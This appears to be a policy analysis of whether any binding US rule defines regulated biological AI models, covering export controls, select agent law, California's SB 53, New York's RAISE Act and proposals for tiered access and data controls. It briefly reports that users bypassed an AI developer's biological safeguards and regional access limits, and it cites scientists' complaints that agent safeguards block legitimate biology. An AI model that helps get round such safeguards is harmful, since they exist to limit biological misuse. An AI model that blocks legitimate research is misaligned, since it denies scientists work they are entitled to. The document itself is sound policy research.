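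The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 8094) would require developers to disclose information about their models. It shares its name with a December 2023 bill from Representatives Don Beyer and Anna Eshoo, which would have directed the Federal Trade Commission to set the disclosure standards. The 2023 bill covered foundation models with more than 30,000 users or 100,000 outputs a month. Its definition of a foundation model resembled the one in Biden's order but used one billion parameters as a guide and set no compute threshold.

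The genome model would be large enough for that definition if it had as many parameters as Evo 2. It is again unclear whether DNA is broad data, and also whether enough people use the model. A popular online service could pass the usage test fairly easily, but the users of a model that researchers download and run themselves would be hard to count. The test also measures popularity, which has little to do with biological danger, since a pathogen design tool with ten users could be far more worrying than a chatbot with a million.

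Study bills avoid the problem of definition because they ask an agency to investigate a danger instead of telling developers what to do:

- The AI and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act (H.R. 4704), from the previous Congress, would have had the health department assess whether AI could help people develop new pathogens or biological and chemical weapons. It lapsed in January 2025.
- S. 501, from the current Congress, would require a public health strategy for responding to threats from the misuse of AI.
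- S. 4363, Senator Kaine's engineering biology bill, would also call for a risk analysis.

An agency could include the genome model in any of these studies, regardless of the model's size. The laboratory that built it would have no new duties, though the findings might lead to some later.

### The end of the 119th Congress

Like the screening bills, the pending AI bills will lapse on January 3, 2027 unless both chambers pass them first. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text in the new Congress, but it gets a new number and must start the committee process over. Romney's bill lapsed at the end of the previous Congress, and Romney left the Senate at the same time, so he could not reintroduce it.

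Congress seems unlikely to pass these bills in the few weeks left. In September, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the chance to act before the November elections was essentially gone, although a few senators were still trying.

The elections may improve the prospects for stricter rules. Democrats are set to control both chambers from January, as Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. But Trump can veto a bill, and Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to override him. Londono expects the veto power to favor modest legislation, since the administration prefers light regulation.

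On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of an AI safety bill, which *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes as wide-ranging. An outline has no legal definitions to apply to the genome model, so the sponsors can still decide whether to cover specialized biological models.

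## Does any binding definition of a regulated biological model survive?

No binding US rule, federal or state, appears to single out AI models because they were trained on biological data. The closest rule is an export control on software for machines that make DNA, but it doesn't cover the biological model Evo 2. Commerce also had an export control on the weights of very large models, whatever their training data, but never enforced it and removed it in November 2026. California regulates frontier models and New York will from January 2027, but both set their thresholds far above any known biological model.

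To replace what the 2023 order did, a rule would have to

- bind private developers, including those that take no federal money;
- define a class of models or software; and
- include in that class models trained mainly on biological data.

The federal research and DNA screening policies don't bind developers as such, and the bills in Congress are not yet law. The remaining possible sources of a binding definition are export controls, the law on pathogens and biological weapons, and state law.

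### The export control on model weights

The Export Administration Regulations are Commerce's rules for sending goods, software and technology abroad. They bind anyone who exports, so a university or a lone programmer has much the same duties as a large company. BIS, the Commerce bureau that ran the AI survey, keeps a list of items that need a license for export to some or all countries. Items subject to the regulations but not on the list are labeled EAR99, and exporters can send them to most countries without a license.

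In January 2025, days before Trump took office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and AI models. The rule added entry 4E091, which covers the weights of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations, to the Commerce Control List. The government's online copy, eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* (2026), still had the entry in August 2026.

For biology, this definition was in one way better than those in most of the bills in Congress. It had no condition about "broad data" or general output, so a large enough DNA model would have qualified. But by the formula BIS told exporters to use for counting operations, Evo 2's total is far below the threshold.

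The entry also had several exclusions:

- It didn't cover weights that the developer had published.
- It didn't cover a private model built from a published one, unless the extra training was very large. The minimum was 2.5 × 10^25 operations, about 11 times what Evo 2 took in total.
- It didn't cover a private model trained with less compute than it would take to match the best published model. The effective threshold would therefore have risen as open-weight models improved.

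A company could have taken a leading open-weight language model, trained it further on as much DNA as was used to train Evo 2, and kept the result secret. It could then have sent the weights abroad without a license under this entry, because the extra training would have been far too small to count.

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that Commerce had only begun to rescind the rule, so it "remains legally in effect" though unenforced. It also found that Commerce should have submitted the non-enforcement policy to Congress.

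On November 19, 2026, a new rule on advanced chips formally rescinded the old one. The law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the entry on model weights among the parts that the new rule removed. Federal regulations therefore contained a definition of a controlled class of AI models for 22 months after the revocation of Order 14110. A biological model could have met that definition in principle, though none was close.

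### Open-weight models and published technology

That entry's exclusion for published weights follows a broader rule. Export regulations generally don't apply to technology or software that has been made public without restrictions on further distribution, for example by posting it on an open website. Evo 2's weights are public, so a new control-list entry for large genome models would not cover them unless BIS also changed the publication rule. Even then, the entry would achieve little because, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* points out, nobody can contain the worldwide distribution of published weights.

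It is doubtful whether a protein model counts as published if its developer lets anyone download it but forbids them to pass it on. A laboratory that emails unpublished weights to a colleague abroad is exporting them, although the weights of a genome model would normally be EAR99 and so need no license for most countries. Much university research is separately excluded from the export rules if the researchers intend to publish the results.

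BIS has narrowed the exclusion for published information before. Since 2020, computer files that a 3D printer can use directly to make certain firearms have stayed under export control even when someone posts them online. The exclusion is therefore a policy choice that BIS can narrow, at least for files that lead almost directly to a weapon. A genome model is further from a weapon than a printable gun file, because someone still has to choose a design and make the organism. A developer would probably also challenge a similar rule for genome models as a restriction on free speech.

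### Bans on helping weapons programs

A separate part of the regulations restricts exports based on how an item will be used. Nobody may export any item subject to the regulations, even one classified as EAR99, without a license if they know it will be used to design, develop, produce or use biological weapons. "Know" includes being aware of a high probability of such use, so an exporter can't avoid the requirement by not asking.

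This rule would apply to an unpublished protein model of any size. It would not apply to Evo 2's public weights, but a separate rule bars US citizens, residents and companies from supporting a foreign biological weapons program without a license, even if the items involved are not under export control. An American who helped a foreign weapons laboratory train Evo 2 on dangerous viruses would break that rule, even though the laboratory could lawfully download the model on its own.

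Deliberately breaking these duties can lead to up to 20 years in prison, but the duties give the government no information about who is building powerful biological models. A developer with no reason to suspect a customer doesn't have to report or test anything.

### Can Commerce control one particular model?

In June 2026, Commerce used export controls without any published definition to make Anthropic withdraw two models. The legal basis is disputed. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) describes two novel steps: treating a model as an item subject to export control, and treating access to the model as an export. If Commerce controlled the models themselves, it did so for the first time, because the 2025 rule had covered only model weights.

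The step about access matters more for biology. Users of a closed model send it questions over the internet, and the weights stay on the developer's servers. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreign citizen can count as exporting it to that person's country, even if the release happens in the United States. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, recent regulations suggest that letting a foreigner use a model does not "release" it in this sense, because BIS has usually required the transfer of something that reveals the technology, such as source code, and has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

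Commerce could probably stop a company from offering foreigners a powerful genome model online if its reading is right, but it could control only the weights if the essay is right. Either way, it could do little about a model whose weights are already public. An order to one company is also not a definition, because other developers can't tell from it whether their own models are covered.

Limits on access also depend on developers' ability to enforce them. The Congressional Research Service notes that in September 2026 Anthropic reported that people had bypassed its biological safeguards, including measures to keep out users from certain regions. Anthropic described the people who did this as working scientists and did not claim that they meant harm.

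### Laboratory equipment and computing power

Commerce has also controlled exports of some equipment that developers need to build biological models. In January 2025, BIS began requiring licenses to send two kinds of laboratory machines to countries including China: advanced flow cytometers, which measure individual cells as they pass through a laser beam, and certain mass spectrometers, which can identify large numbers of proteins in a sample.

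BIS imposed the controls because these machines produce large amounts of high-quality biological data, which could help someone develop AI and biological design tools. This may be the most direct link between biological AI and a binding federal rule since the revocation, and the controls do not appear to have been withdrawn. But they only restrict exports of the machines, so laboratories in the US can still use the machines' data to train any model, and laboratories in China can still train on public data.

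The November 2026 rule covers computing power. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security presents it as a way to keep companies from China and other countries of concern from training advanced models on rented American chips. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide those companies with "significant" computing power.

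The cutoff is high for biology. It is 12 million units on a scale called total processing performance, on which an Nvidia H100 chip scores about 15,800, so a data center could provide roughly 760 such chips without passing it. If each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations per second, as in the cost estimate for the 2023 thresholds, a training run would take

2 × 10^24 ÷ (760 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 6.6 × 10^6 seconds, or about 11 weeks,

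for a genome model of roughly Evo 2's size. A language model of 10^26 operations would take more than ten years. A cutoff that seriously slows the training of a frontier model therefore hardly affects a genome model.

### Entry 2D352, on software for making DNA

One entry on the control list, 2D352, defines a class of biological design software. In the version eCFR showed in August 2026, it covers software that is "designed for nucleic acid assemblers and synthesizers" of a certain kind and "capable of designing and building functional genetic elements from digital sequence data". The November rule on chips does not seem to have changed the entry.

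The entry dates from 2021, after the Australia Group agreed to add such software to its common list. More than 40 countries coordinate export controls against chemical and biological weapons through the group. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Software Capable of Contributing to Biological Weapons Proliferation* notes that the software also has substantial civilian uses. Exporters need a license to send it to most countries outside the group.

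According to ArentFox Schiff's *US Proposes Export Control on Emerging Technology Software*, the machines must be at least partly automated and designed to make continuous DNA or RNA more than 1,500 letters long in a single run, with an error rate below 5%. Many benchtop machines make only short pieces, so software for them would fall outside the entry.

Evo 2 doesn't meet the definition because its developers didn't design it for a machine that builds DNA, and because it can propose a sequence but can't direct a machine to build one. A small protein design tool would normally fall outside the definition for the same reasons. Evo 2's public weights are outside export control whether or not the model meets the definition.

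The answer could change if a company built a design model into a machine's software. Suppose a customer could request an enzyme with certain properties, and the program then designed the gene and ran the machine to make it. That program would fit the entry well if the machine met the standard. The company would need a license to sell the program in many countries, but not in the United States, and it would not have to test the model for dangerous abilities.

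A related entry, 2E001, covers technology for developing this software. It seems unlikely to cover the weights of a genome model, even if a company uses them to write a program for a DNA machine, because the regulations cover only technology that is "peculiarly responsible" for the controlled feature, and a general genome model has many other uses.

The control list also covers some designs, because it includes genetic elements from certain dangerous pathogens and the technology for developing or producing them. An unpublished, AI-generated design for such an element could therefore need an export license, even though the model that produced it doesn't.

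Entry 2D352 is binding and defines a class of software, but it leaves out nearly every biological AI model. It was written when the concern was software that ran laboratory machines.

### Select agents and biological weapons

The select agent rules are the strictest federal controls on pathogens. They apply to anyone in the United States who has, uses or transfers any of several dozen listed pathogens and toxins, whether or not they receive federal funding. Laboratories must register with the government and accept inspections, and staff need security clearance to work with the agents. Violations can lead to fines or prison.

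The rules also cover some DNA and RNA, such as genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus. If a researcher used Evo 2 to reconstruct the genome of such a virus and ordered the molecule, the rules would apply to the molecule when it arrived, but not to the sequence on the researcher's computer or to the model.

A new pathogen might not be covered even after someone made it. In 2021, the health department had to add certain combinations of the viruses behind SARS and COVID-19 to its list of regulated pathogens because the existing entries did not cover them. Regulators might also have to amend the list for a design that resembled no listed virus, and they could do so only after learning about it.

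The criminal ban on biological weapons, section 175 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, does not list the agents it covers. It makes it a crime to knowingly develop, produce, acquire or possess any biological agent, toxin or delivery system "for use as a weapon", or to knowingly help a foreign state or an organization do so. The maximum penalty is life in prison. The section also covers attempts and conspiracies, so prosecutors might use it against someone who had only designed a pathogen on a computer, if they could prove that the person intended it for use as a weapon.

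The law's definition of a biological agent covers microorganisms, infectious substances and their components, natural or synthetic, but not AI models. A developer who released a model for research would commit no crime under section 175, even if a stranger later misused it, because the developer would not have intended a weapon or knowingly helped to make one.

Another federal crime, section 842(p) of the same title, comes closer to covering software. It prohibits distributing information about making or using a weapon of mass destruction if the distributor intends it to be used for a violent federal crime or knows that the recipient does. Giving a would-be attacker a set of pathogen designs could violate it, and so perhaps could giving them a model trained to produce such designs. Publicly posting a general genome model without that intent or knowledge would not.

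These laws can punish an attacker severely, which may deter some people, but they do little to help find a dangerous model before someone misuses it.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California and New York have gone further than Congress in regulating frontier models. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines a foundation model as an AI model that is

- "trained on a broad data set";
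- "designed for generality of output"; and
- "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks".

A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning by its developer. The FRONTIER Act in Congress uses almost the same words, so it raises the same doubts about DNA models.

Evo 2 is too small to meet this definition. The developer of a DNA model above the threshold could again argue that its output isn't general. A regulator could answer that Evo 2's developers advertised modeling and design "across all domains of life", and that a model that writes genes for bacteria, plants and animals is general enough. The developer's argument seems stronger, since the drafters clearly had language models in mind.

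SB 53 addresses biological risk in its definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a frontier model giving "expert-level assistance" with a biological weapon in an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The penalty for a violation can be up to $1 million.

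A nonprofit that trained a huge DNA model would therefore have only the lighter duties, even if the model met the legal definition. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. The department could suggest a lower threshold for biological models, but the legislature would have to adopt it.

New York's RAISE Act originally had a definition that fit biological models better. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 defined a frontier model as an AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs. The definition did not require general output. At Heim's 2024 prices, a DNA model just over the compute threshold would have qualified, though cheaper chips could soon have brought its cost below $100 million. The bill exempted universities doing academic research, but not independent nonprofits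 such as the Arc Institute.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended version largely follows California's definitions, including the one for foundation models, and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amendment removed the wording that would most clearly have covered a very large DNA model. The change makes compliance easier for companies that operate in both states and affects no existing biological model.

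No state appears to have enacted a separate compute threshold for biological models, and no prominent state bill seems to contain one. Coverage under California's earlier and stricter SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, also started at 10^26 operations.

### A disclosure law with a wider definition

One California law might cover Evo 2, although it was not aimed at biological models. Assembly Bill 2013, in effect since January 2026, requires developers who make generative AI systems available to Californians to post a summary of their training data. It applies to both free and paid systems and has no compute threshold.

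The law defines generative AI as AI that can produce synthetic content, "such as text, images, video, and audio", that emulates the structure and characteristics of its training data. Evo 2 produces synthetic DNA that resembles the DNA it was trained on. DNA isn't among the examples, but "such as" suggests the list is incomplete. A protein model that generates new sequences could also qualify, while one that only predicts the effects of mutations probably could not.

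If this reading is right, the law passes all three tests because it binds private developers, defines a class of models and includes some biological ones. But it would be a poor replacement for the 2023 threshold. The legislature wanted transparency about training data, and the law doesn't require developers to assess biological risk or tell the government anything. Many biological models come with scientific papers that already describe their training data in more detail than the law requires. A regulator or court might also decide that the legislature never meant to include DNA.

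### Federal efforts to override state law

The federal government has been trying to limit state AI laws since 2025. The House passed a ten-year moratorium on many of them as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome, and White House advisers to propose legislation that would override state rules.

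The order binds federal agencies but can't repeal state laws. Only Congress or a court can displace them, and neither appears to have displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill would override some state rules if Congress passed them.

This dispute is important for general-purpose models, because the state laws impose duties that no federal law does, but little is currently at stake for biological models. An override could still matter later if it were broad enough to stop a state from adopting its own threshold for biological models when Congress hadn't set one.

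### What two outside assessments concluded

The Congressional Research Service similarly found on November 16, 2026, that Congress has enacted no law creating broad authority to regulate AI, either in general or in the biological sciences.

The service is right that, among laboratory safety rules, only the select agent program carries enforceable penalties. But biological misuse also falls under the weapons ban and export controls, which carry long prison terms and apply well beyond the listed agents. Federal law even regulates a little biological design software, under entry 2D352. The main conclusion still holds, because none of these rules requires anyone to report or test a biological AI model.

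State law is a bigger qualification. The Congressional Research Service cites OpenAI's May 2026 governance framework, which covers biological risk, as an example of industry setting its own rules. But SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow such a framework, while the developer of a genome model can still choose whether to have one.

In August 2026, the Belfer Center recommended that the government "create" a federal framework for advanced AI models and automated laboratories that exceed set levels of computing power and biological capability. The framework would require safety evaluations before release and incident reports afterward. The recommendation implies that no such framework exists, and nothing in current federal law contradicts that. The removal of the export control on model weights three months later eliminated the only remaining federal compute threshold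 for AI models.

### The rules applied to three models

The table applies each rule to an open-weight genome model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations, a small protein design tool sold as a closed program, and a closed general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It assumes large American companies developed the general-purpose model and the protein tool can generate new sequences. "Misuse only" means the rule punishes helping with weapons but does not regulate the model itself.

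| Rule | Whom it binds | Does it define a class of models or software? | Genome model | Protein design tool | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export control on model weights (4E091), removed November 2026 | Exporters, though never enforced | Yes, by training compute | Not covered | Not covered | Covered unless an exclusion applied |
| Export orders about particular models | The company that receives one | No | Unlikely, since the weights are public | Possible | Possible, as in June 2026 |
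| Export controls on weapons-related uses | Exporters and US persons | No | Misuse only | Misuse only | Misuse only |
| Export controls on laboratory machines | Exporters of the machines | No | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| November 2026 rule on computing power | Exporters of advanced chips | No | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Export control on DNA machine software (2D352) | Exporters | Yes, by function | Not covered | Only if built for a qualifying machine | Not covered |
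| Select agent rules | Anyone with a listed agent | No | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Biological weapons ban | Everyone | No | Misuse only | Misuse only | Misuse only |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Yes, by compute and generality | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Yes, by compute and generality | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
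| California's AB 2013 | Developers of public generative AI | Yes, by what the model produces | Arguably covered | Arguably covered | Covered |
| July 2026 research policy | Recipients of federal life-science money | No | Only work with an entity of concern | Only work with an entity of concern | Only work with an entity of concern |
| November 2026 DNA screening policy, once in effect | Federally funded buyers, and suppliers that want their business | No | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
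| Defense Production Act, section 705, until December 11 unless renewed | Anyone the government questions | No | Only if BIS asks | Only if BIS asks | Only if BIS asks |

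## Should the United States write a new definition?

There is a reasonable case for a narrow new definition, but not for bringing back the 2023 threshold. Most biological AI models are harmless, and a dangerous one may well be small, so training compute is a poor way to identify dangerous models. A better definition might be based first on whether a model was trained on certain data about dangerous viruses, and then on tests of what it can do, but nobody has yet shown that this would identify the right models. Other proposals are to check who uses the models, control only the data, regulate only DNA synthesis and laboratories, or wait.

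### What the models can and can't design

The usual starting point is the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), which Executive Order 14110 had requested. It found that AI tools could design fairly simple things, such as single proteins, including toxins, but that none could design a self-replicating pathogen.

A pandemic virus is more complex than a toxin, which is a single molecule. The virus has to enter cells, copy itself, survive the immune system and reach the next person. Biologists don't know the rules that connect those abilities to a genome, so a model has to learn them from data, and there was too little of it. The National Academies recommended an "if-then" approach, in which officials watch for particular developments, such as large new collections of viral data, and respond if they happen.

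Later in 2025, researchers used Evo to design viruses that infect only bacteria. They made 285 of the designs, and 16 worked, as Aharony (2026) notes in *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*. So a model can help design something that replicates, but about 94% of these designs failed, and researchers needed laboratory work to find out which. Aharony also cites a model, trained only on sequences from before 2020, that predicted 66% of the mutations that later became common in the part of the COVID-19 virus that attaches to human cells. Such predictions would be useful both to vaccine developers and to someone trying to defeat a vaccine.

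Researchers at RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found 1,131 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries and assessed 57 of the most advanced, as Zakaria (2026) reports in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*. They rated 13 "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they should get case-by-case follow-up, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. More than 60% of the Red tools were open source.

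The researchers picked the 57 tools for being at the frontier, so this doesn't mean that a quarter of all biological tools are dangerous. They also recommended testing the priority tools in more depth, so the ratings are a list of what to examine first.

The best figures on safeguards come from Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, which covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Only 3.2% had any documented safeguards, and over half of those were frontier language models. Excluding frontier language models, the share was 1.4%. Developers reported testing 2.3% of all the models for dangerous abilities. Many of these tools probably don't need safeguards, but hardly anyone has checked which ones do.

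### Regulating models by compute and capability

The Belfer Center's plan from August 2026 would fix the most obvious fault of the 2023 order, which sorted models by size regardless of what they could do. Congress would authorize CAISI to define covered models, set risk thresholds, test models and fine developers. Developers would have to test for biological misuse before release and again after major updates. The biological rules could also apply to models below the compute threshold for general-purpose models, so they could cover Evo 2.

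An agency with this power could adjust the definition as evidence came in. Congress would find that difficult, and so would the under secretary in the FRONTIER Act, who could only raise the threshold.

The plan also covers combinations of AI systems, which matter more each year. The Belfer Center describes an exercise that Anthropic reported in June 2026, in which pairs of generalist biologists used the company's newest language models for beneficial work. Expert graders thought the pairs' protocols were at least as good as those of specialist teams. One pair took about 16 hours to finish a task that the graders thought might take 40 to 95 working days without AI. Rules that covered only genome models would not apply to language models used in this way.

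However, the compute half of the trigger is hard to defend. Epoch AI doesn't think compute is the main constraint on biological models, and suspects it matters even less for abilities related to misuse. Data seems to matter more. *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, published by the AI policy research organization GovAI, leaves open whether compute is a good proxy for the risk of these tools. Known training runs range from about 10^17 to 10^24 operations. A threshold low enough to catch a small but worrying influenza model would also catch many harmless tools.

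The capability half also needs work. One of the center's recommendations would extend the rules to smaller models that either exceed certain biological capabilities or were trained on biological data. Read literally, the second condition covers more than 1,000 models in Epoch AI's database, most of them from universities. Requiring both conditions would be much more sensible.

The proposed tests also fit language models better. They ask whether a model can

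- write usable protocols for making or modifying a pathogen;
- help non-experts get past gaps in their practical knowledge;
- improve a pathogen's virulence, immune evasion or delivery;
- get around existing biosafety and biosecurity controls.

Only the last two provide much information about a model like Evo 2, so CAISI would need separate tests for biological models, much as CSIS proposed for voluntary testing.

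Universities would also face costs. The center suggests offering tax credits, faster procurement and protection from liability to developers that exceed the minimum, but tax credits aren't worth much to a nonprofit laboratory. Free testing by CAISI would be more useful, and would give the government results it could compare.

### Checking who uses the tools

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello 2026), a paper for NTI, would let developers build what they like but have them limit who gets the riskier tools. The framework relies on the difference between downloading a model and using it through an API, a connection that lets people send requests to a model on someone else's servers. A developer who offers a model through an API can watch for unusual use, keep the safeguards in place and cut off a user's access. The developer can do none of this once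 someone has downloaded the model, so the framework sets stricter conditions for downloads than for API use for every tool above the lowest risk level.

| Risk level | Example | Who could download the full model | Who could use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether proteins will bind to other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A broad protein or genome model that nobody has validated in experiments | Identified, legitimate users | Anyone |
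| 3, medium | A model that redesigns one gene therapy virus to avoid existing immunity | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identified, legitimate users |
| 4, high | A model trained on high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments | The same, with a specific project that needs the tool | The same, with a reason to use the tool |

At level 2, an institutional email address and a quick check of the user's affiliation might be enough. Level 3 adds better proof of identity and some sign that the person belongs to the scientific community. At level 4, someone would check the grant or other project documents.

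The level 2 example sounds a lot like Evo 2. At level 2, anyone could have used Evo 2 online but would have had to register to get the weights. Evo 2 might get a higher rating today, because the framework calls for more caution when novel designs have been validated experimentally.

An API can also widen access, since many biologists lack the computers and programming skills to run a large model themselves. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue for checking users instead of filtering outputs, because nobody can reliably predict what a new biological sequence will do. They prefer checks modeled on banks' anti-money-laundering checks.

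Scientists may not accept this. When Google DeepMind first offered AlphaFold 3 only through a restricted web service, prominent researchers objected in an open letter. Within six months the company published the code for running it and let eligible academics request the weights. This was still a form of managed access, so a compromise is possible, at least for a company with plenty of money and staff.

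University laboratories have less of both. Turner (2026), in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, points out that promotion committees have only recently begun to reward scientists for publishing code and weights. They would probably give little credit for a managed access release, and somebody would have to pay for the servers for years. Only 3.8% of the models in Epoch AI's database are available exclusively through an API.

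The checks could also be unfair to legitimate scientists at new or poor institutions, particularly in developing countries. CEPI, an international foundation that funds vaccine development, has faced this problem while planning managed access to its own AI system for pandemic preparedness. It wants clear criteria set in advance so that responsible users anywhere can get access.

Even perfect checks would do nothing about models people have already downloaded. Checks may also become easier to bypass. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of large AI developers, warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to approximate parts of a restricted tool from published papers and open-source software.

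Carter and Butchello address their recommendations to funders, developers and hosting platforms, so they don't require a law. The Belfer Center wants Congress to make tiered access binding and the government to run a secure hosting service for developers who can't afford one. The hosting service seems worth trying first because it would remove the main practical objection to tiered access. Making tiered access binding would also require a legal definition of each risk level, and the current definitions rest on judgments that careful people could make differently.

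### Controlling a small set of data

A third group would regulate some of what goes into the models. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) make this proposal in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science*. An overlapping group gives more technical detail in a related paper, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues' *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026). It sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels:

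- Level 0 is nearly all biological data, which would stay open.
- Level 1 is data from which a model could learn the general patterns of viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as their genomes.
- Level 2 links viruses that could cause animal pandemics to traits such as which species they infect.
- Level 3 links viruses likely to infect humans to traits such as transmissibility and immune evasion.
- Level 4 covers variants of potential pandemic viruses in which such traits are stronger than in known natural strains.

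The restrictions would apply only to newly created data. At level 1, the data's host would mainly manage and record access. At levels 3 and 4, scientists would run their code on the data inside a secure computing environment, and only results that had passed a check could leave.

Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. The rules would bind all scientists, including those in private companies, and would include deadlines for decisions and a right to appeal. Measurements of how mutations help an influenza virus escape antibodies would probably be at level 3 or 4, although the AI-ready data bill might require a laboratory to format the same results for AI training.

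Controlling access to pathogen data is attractive because good data is expensive and takes expertise to produce, while code and computing power are easy to get. ESM3 and Evo 2 both did worse on virus-related tasks when their developers withheld viral data from training, which suggests that the data matters. But leaving data out of an open-weight model's training has not proved a lasting safeguard. Access controls on the data itself are meant to address this, and could make it safer to release models openly.

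Bloomfield and colleagues' levels may not contain the right data. They assume that measurements of what viruses do are especially important for dangerous abilities. They acknowledge that several models predict how well viruses will do from sequences alone, and that the levels would need revising if models can learn enough from sequences. The COVID-19 prediction that Aharony cites casts some doubt on their assumption, since sequences from before the pandemic were already very informative. Much of the existing data is also public and would remain so.

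The other worry is that access controls could slow the response to an outbreak. Turner's *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines January 2020. Scientists shared the virus's first genome on January 10 and were soon measuring how the virus attached to human cells, work that might have been at level 3 or 4. Vaccine developers used such data before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. The *Science* proposal allows exceptions for outbreaks, but an expert panel would have had to grant one before anyone knew how serious the disease was. An automatic exception for newly discovered human viruses, with a review afterward, might solve this, but it would also open some dangerous data to everyone.

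This proposal would still restrict some models, because its secure environments would prevent users from taking out the raw weights of those trained on the most hazardous data. In Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues' *AI and biosecurity* (2024), some of the same researchers also asked governments to evaluate advanced biological models and impose safety measures if necessary.

The United States could also use the levels to write a legal definition of a regulated model as one trained on data from level 3 or 4. Like a compute threshold, this definition would let developers know before training whether they were covered, and it would not apply to most biologists. It would miss a model that learned the same things from ordinary sequences, so regulators would still need to test some models it didn't cover.

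### Regulating only synthesis and laboratories

A biological design can't infect anyone until somebody makes it, so perhaps the law should regulate only production. There are far fewer DNA suppliers than AI tools, and controls on suppliers also work against people who don't use AI. When the Belfer Center asked experts for worst-case scenarios, several described ones that needed no AI.

Congress would start with the mandatory screening that the current bills propose. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, a separate paper, proposes adding federal licenses for sensitive laboratory equipment. Buyers would need approval before a purchase, and the government would track who owned each machine. Remote-controlled laboratories and contract research companies also need attention, because no uniform rule requires them to check their customers or the experiments those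 customers order. Both Belfer papers recommend such measures alongside rules for AI, but Congress could adopt them alone without defining a biological model.

This approach has the best record of becoming policy and probably offers the most protection for the burden it imposes. Its weakness is that it relies heavily on one barrier. In 2017, Canadian researchers reconstructed an infectious horsepox virus from DNA fragments ordered from a company that screened its orders. They were legitimate scientists, but the screening would not have stopped someone else. AI-altered proteins have since exposed further gaps in screening, and cheaper machines and automated laboratories are making the physical work easier. A hostile government could also make its own DNA, though an American rule on models would hardly stop it either.

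### Waiting

The case against a new rule on models rests partly on the National Academies' findings and partly on the state of the research. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the available studies, found that neither language models nor biological AI tools posed an immediate risk. It also found that much of the literature was speculative or didn't explain its methods well. A definition based on speculation could easily be wrong, as the 2023 one arguably was.

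Restrictions can hold back useful research, and the loss is easy to overlook because nobody sees research that didn't happen. Scientists interviewed for NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) said the safeguards on AI agents often get in the way of legitimate biology. Those safeguards come from companies with large safety teams, but a small laboratory with one overworked programmer might respond to restrictions by not releasing a useful model.

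Parts of this case are outdated. A 2024 RAND study found that language models made no significant difference to plans for biological attacks, but it used models from 2023. In a 2026 trial that the Belfer Center describes, novices with language models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. Lack of laboratory skill is still a real obstacle. A 2025 laboratory study found tentative evidence that AI helps with this too, but it had only ten participants.

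The more serious problem is that an open-weight release can't be undone, so a rule written after a model proved dangerous would come too late for that model. Supporters of waiting can answer that the if-then approach is meant to address this, but it requires someone to test whether the condition has been met, and hardly anyone tests these models now. Waiting would be much easier to defend if the government ran the tests and said in advance which results would lead to a rule.

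### What evidence would settle it

A government could adopt several of these proposals at once. A RAND strategy from August 2026 combines nine measures, including protection for both biological tools and datasets, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). People who disagree about which proposal to adopt first often disagree about facts, most of which researchers could investigate with harmless organisms.

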